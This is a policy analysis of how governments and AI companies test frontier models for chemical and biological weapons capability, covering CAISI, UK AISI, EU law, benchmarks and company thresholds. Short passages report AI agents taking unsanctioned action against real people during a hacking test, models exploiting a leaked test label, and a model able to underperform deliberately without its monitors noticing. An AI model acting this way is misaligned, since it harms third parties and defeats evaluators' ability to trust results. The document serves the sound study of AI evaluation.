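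The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, so the claim is difficult to check. Critics worried that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Either could be true, but if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether appointees have softened its findings.

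The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It replied that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The force is a team of four, led by Jay Clayton, a former head of the US financial markets regulator, and its job is to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Coordination would help because so many agencies now share the testing, but it doesn't replace the specialists who left.

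CAISI still publishes some of its work. By late October it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and on 24 November it issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. The guide could improve the tests that companies and academics run, but it does not disclose what the center has found in the models it has already examined.

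### Where should the testing sit?

People who want stronger government testing disagree about who should do it. CAISI already has signed agreements with the companies, and perhaps their trust, and it can bring in other agencies through TRAINS. But Lutnick was able to rename and redirect it on his own in 2025, and its funding is small for the number of models it is supposed to follow.

The June order gives the NSA a role because of its expertise in hacking, and the agency also has secure facilities, money and experience with secrets. Liu objects that its director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody else can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These non-profit organisations work mainly for the government, and their contracts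 restrict other work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but argues that the centres she names already have secure buildings and technical staff. Her proposal is about cyber tests, and she chose the centres for their record in AI and cybersecurity. The case for a second opinion applies just as well to biology and is arguably stronger there. It is fairly clear when a model has broken into a computer, but specialists can disagree about how much the same biology answers would help an attacker.

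The Energy Department's laboratories have a better claim than the NSA to test models for chemical and biological threats. Ten of them belong to TRAINS, they can handle classified material, and the department has already tested a commercial model for nuclear risks. But the department also wants AI companies as partners. NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science, with help from the private sector. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for its own research might hesitate to publish unfavourable findings about them.

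Private auditors are the remaining option, and the accord already assumes they exist. Some proposals would also have the government license them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify models, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Private firms can hire quickly and pay well. But the developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report favorably. Most auditors also lack access to classified weapons information. They could check a company's procedures and run unclassified tests, but the most sensitive questions would still need a government laboratory.

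The lack of agreed methods for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability is a practical problem for all these proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points this out in criticising one proposal for federal regulation, which would leave CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would test. The institute is right that a legal duty to pass an undefined test means little. But the companies know their models best, and a government that waited for agreed methods would not have tested any models yet.

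### What Congress has considered

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. In December 2024, senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to get approval from a new Commerce Department office before releasing them. The office would have looked at biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber threats. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

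The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead create a testing programme in the Energy Department, including classified tests. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. This is much closer to what a classified chemical or biological programme would need than anything in the June directives, because testers would no longer depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

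Such measures are often easier to pass in the annual defence authorisation act than as separate bills. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, but only those the department itself uses. Like NSPM-11, this provision mainly addresses whether the military can rely on its tools.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, collects the legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI in an appendix of about 15 pages. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser when he signed the 2024 memorandum. The report covers the biological risks of general-purpose models under prevention, alongside controls on biological data, specialised AI tools and DNA synthesis, so testing is one barrier among several. It also examines two legal ways to influence developers. Liability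 would make companies pay for harm that their models contribute to, and the Defense Production Act gives presidents certain powers over private industry. Biden used that act in 2023 to require companies to report their tests, which suggests that a future president could restore the requirement without waiting for Congress.

### What California and New York require

There is no federal statute, so the firmest legal duties come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main requirements fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon as such a risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,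 or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

When these companies release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

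Neither state tests models itself or requires companies to have them tested by outsiders. A developer can choose its own biology tests, as long as it describes them honestly and does what it promised. Developers of specialised biological AI models are mostly not covered by these laws, because they have generally used far less computing power than California's threshold. The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would set up a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

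## How do the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments go about it?

A British government institute tests AI models itself, with the developers' consent. The European Union legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce chemical and biological risks, and since August 2026 it can fine those that don't. Chinese official bodies have published warnings about the same risks but much less about how anyone checks for them. Government institutes from several countries also run joint tests, but so far these have not covered chemical or biological risks.

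### How UK AISI gets access to models

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the British industry body ADS. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. An AISI job advertisement lists virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists among the institute's chemical and biological team. CAISI has to borrow most of that expertise from other agencies.

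Like CAISI, UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In the winter of 2023–24 it began testing models before their release, and it has since made agreements with developers. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and signed with CAISI the same day.

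In return, developers can learn about safety gaps from a tester before release, which they would much prefer to learning about them from the news afterwards. News Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. These results come from tests of safeguards, and they don't show how much the instructions would have helped anyone.

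Consent matters less for models with open weights, since anyone can download and test them. UK AISI has tested the hacking abilities of open Chinese models this way and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has published no equivalent figure for biology. Such testing also happens after release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

Within government, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the intelligence agencies and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which runs Britain's main centre for chemical and biological defence research at Porton Down. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, says the institute shares findings with British policymakers, the US government and national security partners. It also tells developers about worrying capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggests fixes.

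### What the institute publishes and what it withholds

UK AISI is fairly open about most of its work but much less open about chemistry and biology. Its research agenda mentions more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability and includes a sample question for its work on crime. For "dual-use science", which covers chemical and biological misuse, a footnote states that the agenda omits details.

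For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. In chemistry and biology, models outperformed PhD-level experts on several kinds of task. The report aggregates results to show trends, and the tasks behind them are "representative subsets" of a larger collection that the institute keeps private.

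The institute often names the model when it writes about hacking. In 2026 it published separate assessments of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, with CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3. As of late October, it had published no such assessment of a single model's biological capabilities on its blog. This is probably deliberate, because malicious readers could learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at a dangerous task. But it also means that outsiders can't find out whether a company released a model despite a bad biology result.

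The institute has found it easier to publish research on safeguards. On 26 October 2026 it published two studies of specialised biological AI models, which the US order of June 2026 mostly does not cover. One tests whether leaving hazardous data out of a model's training makes it safer to release with open weights, and the other tests whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information.

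During a routine hacking test run by UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed the incident, and in October it described how it had tightened the security of its tests and said that work remained. Chemical and biological testers face the same risk, since they too may run highly capable agents with the safeguards switched off.

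### MI5's warning

On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned in his annual speech on threats to Britain that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens.

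McCallum, who sees intelligence that AI companies don't, was concerned that relatively unskilled attackers could gain a "capability uplift" from AI unless governments put effective guardrails around the technology, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He said this danger had not yet materialised, but MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. Press accounts of his speech mention no case involving biology.

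MI5 launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026. EconoTimes reports that the centre is based at MI5 and draws on UK AISI and other agencies. It fills a gap by combining UK AISI's expertise in testing models with MI5's expertise in investigating the people who might misuse them. The public may see little of its work, because much of the intelligence will be secret.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

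Eleven days after the speech, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new organisation whose name is easily confused with UK AISI's. The lab will use AI to defend against all biological threats, including natural outbreaks. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives it two initial tasks: detecting emerging threats earlier, and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The announcement does not mention testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

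| | UK AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Find out what AI models can do and whether their safeguards work | Use AI models to detect and respond to biological threats |
| Legal form | Part of government | Independent non-profit |
| Role of AI companies | They provide models for testing | They provide models as tools, plus credits and technical support |
| Status | Testing since 2023 | Announced on 24 October 2026 |

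The government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, but the announcement lists no cash from either company. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through a programme for vetted users. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, similar access and dedicated technical support. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, and they can pay for AI but not for biologists or laboratory equipment. The lab will therefore have less than the headline £300 million to spend as it chooses.

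Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will also take part. The lab will work with Dstl and the government agencies for human and animal health, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs.

It makes sense to keep the lab separate from UK AISI, because an organisation that depends on two companies for most of its computing would be badly placed to judge whether their models were too dangerous to release. The lab could still help UK AISI indirectly, since its scientists will be skilled biologists using some of the most capable models with fewer restrictions than the public faces, and there is little evidence on how much AI helps such people. The government has not said whether the lab will share what it learns.

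### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for such models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules also cover models with open weights.

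Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it as a malicious user would
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them promptly
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on from hackers.

The Act's preamble cites lower barriers to making or using chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk, but the article does not mention these weapons.

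The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signatories must always consider four risks, including the risk that a model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They define levels of risk in advance, largely by what a model can do, and decide which they would accept. They then test the model and, normally before releasing it, send a report with their reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators. They have to publish summaries of their plans and reports only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

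Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them either way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act, and the Commission uses the Code as a guide in judging whether it does.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million for each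 violation. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable powers.

The Act may not cover some specialised biological AI models at all, including ones that could help an expert do harm. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text, which a protein-design tool usually can't. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

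### Three weaknesses in the European system

The duties are broad, so developers have a lot of freedom in meeting them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that this makes oversight of biological risks difficult in three ways.

Developers' results are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and formats. One company might report how much better novices did with its model than with the internet, and another how its model compared with experts on a written test. An official who received both reports could not tell which model was more dangerous.

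Most evaluations have also focused on the public version of a model. Companies increasingly give vetted scientists a version with fewer restrictions, which may carry quite different risks. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will use such a version. A company that tested only its public chatbot could conclude that its safeguards worked without learning what would happen if a malicious user gained access to a vetted account.

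The last weakness is that regulators know little about how developers monitor biological risks before and after release, who in the company is told about a problem, or how the company responds.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. Developers would evaluate the versions they give to vetted users, set up procedures to monitor and report incidents, and report how well their safeguards resist misuse. They would also state in advance what they would do if a model reached a given capability level, and report uplift in a standard format. Some of this would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

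Stating in advance how to respond to test results may be the most valuable of these. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review based partly on expert interviews, describes a field that has produced many tests without first agreeing how much risk is tolerable, so no one can tell from the results what to do. The standard format is harder to get right because researchers still disagree about what uplift means, and CAISI's guide to measuring it is only a draft. Fixing a format too early could lock in poor methods. Even so, regulators could now ask for a few basic facts, such as who took part in a study, what resources they had and which version of the model they used.

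### China

China's official guidance has covered chemical and biological risks from AI since at least September 2024, when a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use chemical and biological weapons. It also advised developers to leave sensitive data about such weapons out of training. A second version kept the warning a year later. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties.

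China has binding rules, but they are mainly meant to control what chatbots tell the public, especially about politics. Since August 2023, companies that offer many kinds of public chatbot have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A model that passed could still be very good at biology.

The most detailed Chinese work on testing comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross, covering biological and chemical risks among others. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and judged that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar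 position on their own models that year.

Teran writes that rivalry between the United States and China makes official cooperation on biosecurity difficult, but that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts are still useful. These talks may help each side understand how the other tests its models, though they cannot commit either government to anything.

### The international network and the weapons convention

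In November 2024, government institutes that test AI formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members included the US, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In a joint exercise that AISI described in July 2025, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity threats. The network's published work in 2026 has mainly been about good testing practice, which was the subject of a meeting in Seoul that summer.

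AISI lists no network exercise on chemistry or biology up to October 2026. Secrecy is a likely reason. In the joint tests of 2024, UK AISI kept its biology findings out of the public reports even though its only partner was the American institute. Agreeing on what to share would be harder in a network with many more members. The network could still do useful work without handling dangerous material, such as agreeing how many times to run a test or what to report about participants.

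The Biological Weapons Convention, which China has joined, is the obvious forum for countries outside the network. A working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its mandate includes scientific developments and how to check that members comply, so AI falls within its scope, but the members have agreed no rules on testing AI models. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. That system would look for weapons programmes, not test whether a chatbot could help to start one.

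### How the approaches compare

The table sets the three foreign systems beside CAISI's.

| | Voluntary or binding | Before or after release | Who runs the tests | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | Voluntary | Both | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | Guidance on methods, but few recent results |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Both | UK AISI | Aggregated results on chemistry and biology; results for named models on hacking |
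| European Union | Binding Act, voluntary Code | Report due before release, with updates afterwards | Developers and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| China | Binding registration, voluntary guidance on weapons risks | Registration before release | Mainly developers | Official guidance and some research results |

The British arrangement is better at finding things out. UK AISI chooses its own tests, can consult people who know classified information, and has compared more than 30 models by its own methods, which avoids the problem of incompatible company reports. Its weakness is that a developer can refuse access, or offer only a few days with a model just before launch. Because the institute relies on developers' goodwill, it also has a reason to be tactful in public, though its blunt reports on hacking suggest that this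 hasn't silenced it.

The European arrangement is better at making companies act. A developer that ignores a serious biological risk can lose access to a very large market, and companies that dislike the Code must still answer to the Commission. But the AI Office mostly sees results from the tests developers choose to run, and it will struggle to challenge a weak biology evaluation without specialists who could design a better one.

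The EU and Britain could each build on the other's strengths. The Commission already has the legal power to test models itself or appoint experts to do it, so the EU would need skilled people and secure facilities more than new legislation. Britain has the people but would need a law. Parliament could require developers to give UK AISI access before release, so that access no longer depended on goodwill, and still leave the decision to release with the company. The main objection is that developers now share unfinished models and technical details that a law might not cover, and they might hand over only the legal minimum once their lawyers were involved.

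## What can tests without laboratory work show?

Tests on a computer can show that a model lacks a skill an attacker would need. They are much worse at showing that a model would make an attack succeed, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice. By mid-2026 the leading models had outscored every expert on the best-known question sets, so those sets no longer offered much reassurance. Testers also use harder questions, long conversations between models and specialists, and tasks that AI agents carry out with software.

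### Question sets

The main example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the American non-profit SecureBio published in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. They chose questions about dual-use methods and left out overtly hazardous material.

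Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. They could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialisms, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

The strict marking makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist will get all six right only about 22% of the time (0.78<sup>6</sup>). A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 53%, more than double the virologist's score, though it is 12 percentage points better on each statement.

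In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every one of the experts. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. By September the record was 57.8%, set by GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

These scores don't show whether someone could carry out a procedure or obtain the materials. The tests also give the models a list of possible answers to choose from, which people working in a laboratory don't have.

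The scores would mean little if the models had seen the questions in training. SecureBio tried to write questions that people couldn't answer by searching online, and in July 2026 it released a second version with 279 questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model. Astra scored 57.7% on the new version, almost the same as on the old one. A model that had memorised the old questions should have done worse on the new ones, unless the two versions share many questions.

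### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A test can rule out a danger if it measures something an attacker needs. A model that gets basic virology wrong will not be much help with a virus, so a low score is reassuring, as long as the testers got the model's best performance. A high score does not establish a danger, because no set of questions comes close to showing that a person with the model would probably succeed.

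Question sets were therefore most useful while models did badly on them. Once a model beats the experts, its score can no longer rule out the danger, but it doesn't confirm the danger either. According to its *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI was already in this position in July 2025, when it turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Testers call a question set saturated when higher scores no longer give them useful information, though the word usually suggests scores near 100%. OpenAI starts to worry when a model scores 31% on the VCT, roughly the score of a virologist who does better than four-fifths of the others. Astra gets more than two in five questions wrong, but OpenAI would have drawn the same conclusion from a score of 45% or 75%, so the VCT is saturated for this decision.

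AI models have quickly caught up with experts on harder questions too. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions on matters that only a handful of specialists know. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must or must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% in mid-2026, more than any expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Finding enough specialists to set a human baseline is also hard. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the only specialist who matched or outscored the model had answered just two of the questions.

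### How refusals change the score

Developers train models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer in a raw score. The table shows how much refusals affected GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 on the four tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help novices.

| Test | Expert baseline | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's raw score | Score if refusals count as successes |
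|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 open questions | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, 60 multiple-choice questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 open questions | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the know-how questions, Astra falls well short of the threshold or passes it easily, depending on how refusals are counted. SecureBio usually excludes refused questions, which would give roughly 86%. OpenAI's method gives 90%, which is an upper bound on what the model can do. An upper bound suits a company trying to rule out danger, but anyone who treats it as a measurement will overestimate the model's ability. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its scores to more frequent refusals.

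Refusals can also be hard to identify. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes gave a refusal followed by much of the answer.

The low score on published protocols is odd, given that Astra did well on protocols that aren't available online. Small baselines may be part of the reason, since with 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. OpenAI thinks the know-how questions and the unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both.

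### Conversations with specialists

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and follow up on whatever looks worrying. Three SecureBio scientists did this with two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. All three had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience with viruses and microbes. They compared the answers with those of GPT-5.4 and relied on their own judgement, without a score or a control group.

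This method can reveal things that nobody would have thought to test. The scientists described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real study that had not yet been published. It tended to discuss ideas but hold back practical detail. The scientists thought this probably made it less useful to novices, but that experienced people might still use it to find bottlenecks and choose a direction.

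A few months later, SecureBio's specialists questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but that a person still had to make up for its weak judgement.

These are the opinions of a few people, and another team might have disagreed. SecureBio also had GPT-5.5 for only a week, whereas a determined attacker could spend months with a model. If specialists find nothing alarming in 22 hours, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. An alarming conversation is stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a question set, because a specialist can judge whether a whole plan makes sense, although nobody has tested whether the plan works.

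### Tasks for agents

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do three genetic engineering tasks on a computer. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that would join up correctly, redesign pieces so that suppliers' safety checks would miss them, and write code for a laboratory robot. They had programming tools and, for two of the tasks, web search. Software marked the results against fixed criteria and gave partial credit, so the researchers could run every task ten times with each model.

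The human baseline came from biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience who had also programmed for at least two years. Each earned $200 per task and had up to five hours, without help from AI. The table gives average scores out of 1. The models are from 2025 and early 2026.

| Task | Experts | Number of experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 12 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Avoiding suppliers' checks | 0.22 | 13 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
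| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 9 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that all eight models beat the median expert on all three tasks. However, four models refused all or nearly all of the task on suppliers' checks, so only the other four support the claim for that task. Models did best where they could draw on published methods and worst on the task on suppliers' checks, for which none exist.

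The comparison probably favours the models, because the tasks required programming and some experts lost marks through coding errors. In their ordinary work, many of the experts would have used dedicated design software or done the job by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people use their normal tools in future tests.

The tasks also cover only three steps of a long process. SecureBio cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that its findings do not show that AI has definitively made it easier to develop a biological weapon. The tasks are still more informative than a question set, because an agent that does a step correctly has shown that it can do that step. The robot code also worked in practice in three trials with o4-mini-high, a 2025 model. A person passed error messages back to the model until its script ran, and the robot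 assembled the DNA correctly each time.

Newer models can manage longer tasks. In one SecureBio test, agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. In September 2026, a version of GPT-6 Astra that does not refuse requests recovered 83% of the tools' published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had reported 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, so the tasks or the version of the model must have changed. Scores from different reports may therefore not be comparable, even if the test has the same name.

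Agents can sometimes find the answer, or a hint of it, in the test environment, which makes them look more capable than they are. OpenAI has retired a test in which models had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It had not told the models that only one would bind, but some trial versions of its models worked this out from a software label that included the words "single_true".

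A model that recognises a test may look less capable than it is. xAI has observed that its Grok 4.6 often examines the files in a test environment for signs of what the user intends, and refuses if they don't fit the stated purpose. OpenAI found that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. This weakens any conclusion that relies on a low score, though it doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests. As a partial remedy, OpenAI also runs its most demanding biology tests on a version of the model without refusals. This prevents refusals from lowering the scores, but that version could still underperform deliberately.

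### The British results

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures are now several generations old.

One of AISI's question sets has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first outscored these experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 1.6 times as high as the experts, or roughly 61%. On troubleshooting in biology, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high, or about 83%. AISI uses other AI models to mark these answers, and says that checking the quality of the automatic markers is still a significant part of its work.

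AISI also had models write laboratory procedures, which AI markers scored from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Models first produced workable procedures in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of questions with photographs, and no model beat them until mid-2025.

The models failed most clearly on a design task with several stages. Agents could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even from vague instructions, but had trouble finishing the design and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio saw a similar problem in 2025, with agents that used protein-design tools effectively but were inconsistent over a whole series of steps. This may be changing, since GPT-6 Astra was the first model to design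 usable proteins within the limits of SecureBio's design task.

### What the companies conclude

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known threats and a higher one for new threats.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without human help | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: High, not Critical |
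| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026: CB-1, not CB-2 |

Both companies already apply extra safeguards to models at the lower threshold. OpenAI did so for all three versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as well as its rivals in SecureBio's tests, but those scores alone don't show which of Google's thresholds it has reached.

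The open question is whether a model has reached the higher threshold. OpenAI answers it with four tests in which a model predicts the results of real experiments, mostly from unpublished data. It reasons that a model that does badly at such limited predictions probably can't do the harder work of designing something new. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. It came closest on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect the protein's performance, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured results. The threshold is 0.600, and a simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so Astra did no better on this test.

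These tests can still rule something out, which the question sets no longer can. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It based three of the four on its own discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those thresholds are too high, a model could become dangerous while still scoring below them.

Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall short of CB-2. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did fall short, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 in the same category, partly because it seemed no riskier than Mythos 5. Anthropic again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

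An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that this decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from 28 May 2026. They want new third-party tests and an independent risk assessment. Automated tests would be cheaper to repeat with every new model, but Anthropic is asking whether a model can replace a rare expert, and it is hard to see how software alone could grade a test of that.

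### Who marks the work

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, sets the pass mark and interprets the result, and it makes money from releasing the model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added three new ones. It also published Astra's results on the retired tests, which the model had failed by a wide margin. This suggests that OpenAI didn't change the tests to get a more favourable result.

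Outside testers can check some of a developer's results. OpenAI's raw VCT score for Astra was 55.8% and SecureBio's, which left out refusals, was 57.8%, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have understated the result. SecureBio says OpenAI offered advice on getting the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that SecureBio kept control of its own methods. SecureBio has also published the principles it follows as an independent assessor.

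It is not fully independent, because it needs developers' permission to test a model before release and earns money from some of them. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and has supplied them with data for making models safer. It also works for CAISI and the EU's AI Office, which makes it less dependent on any one customer. But companies and governments in the US and Europe are therefore relying on the same small group of test writers, and could all miss the same risks.

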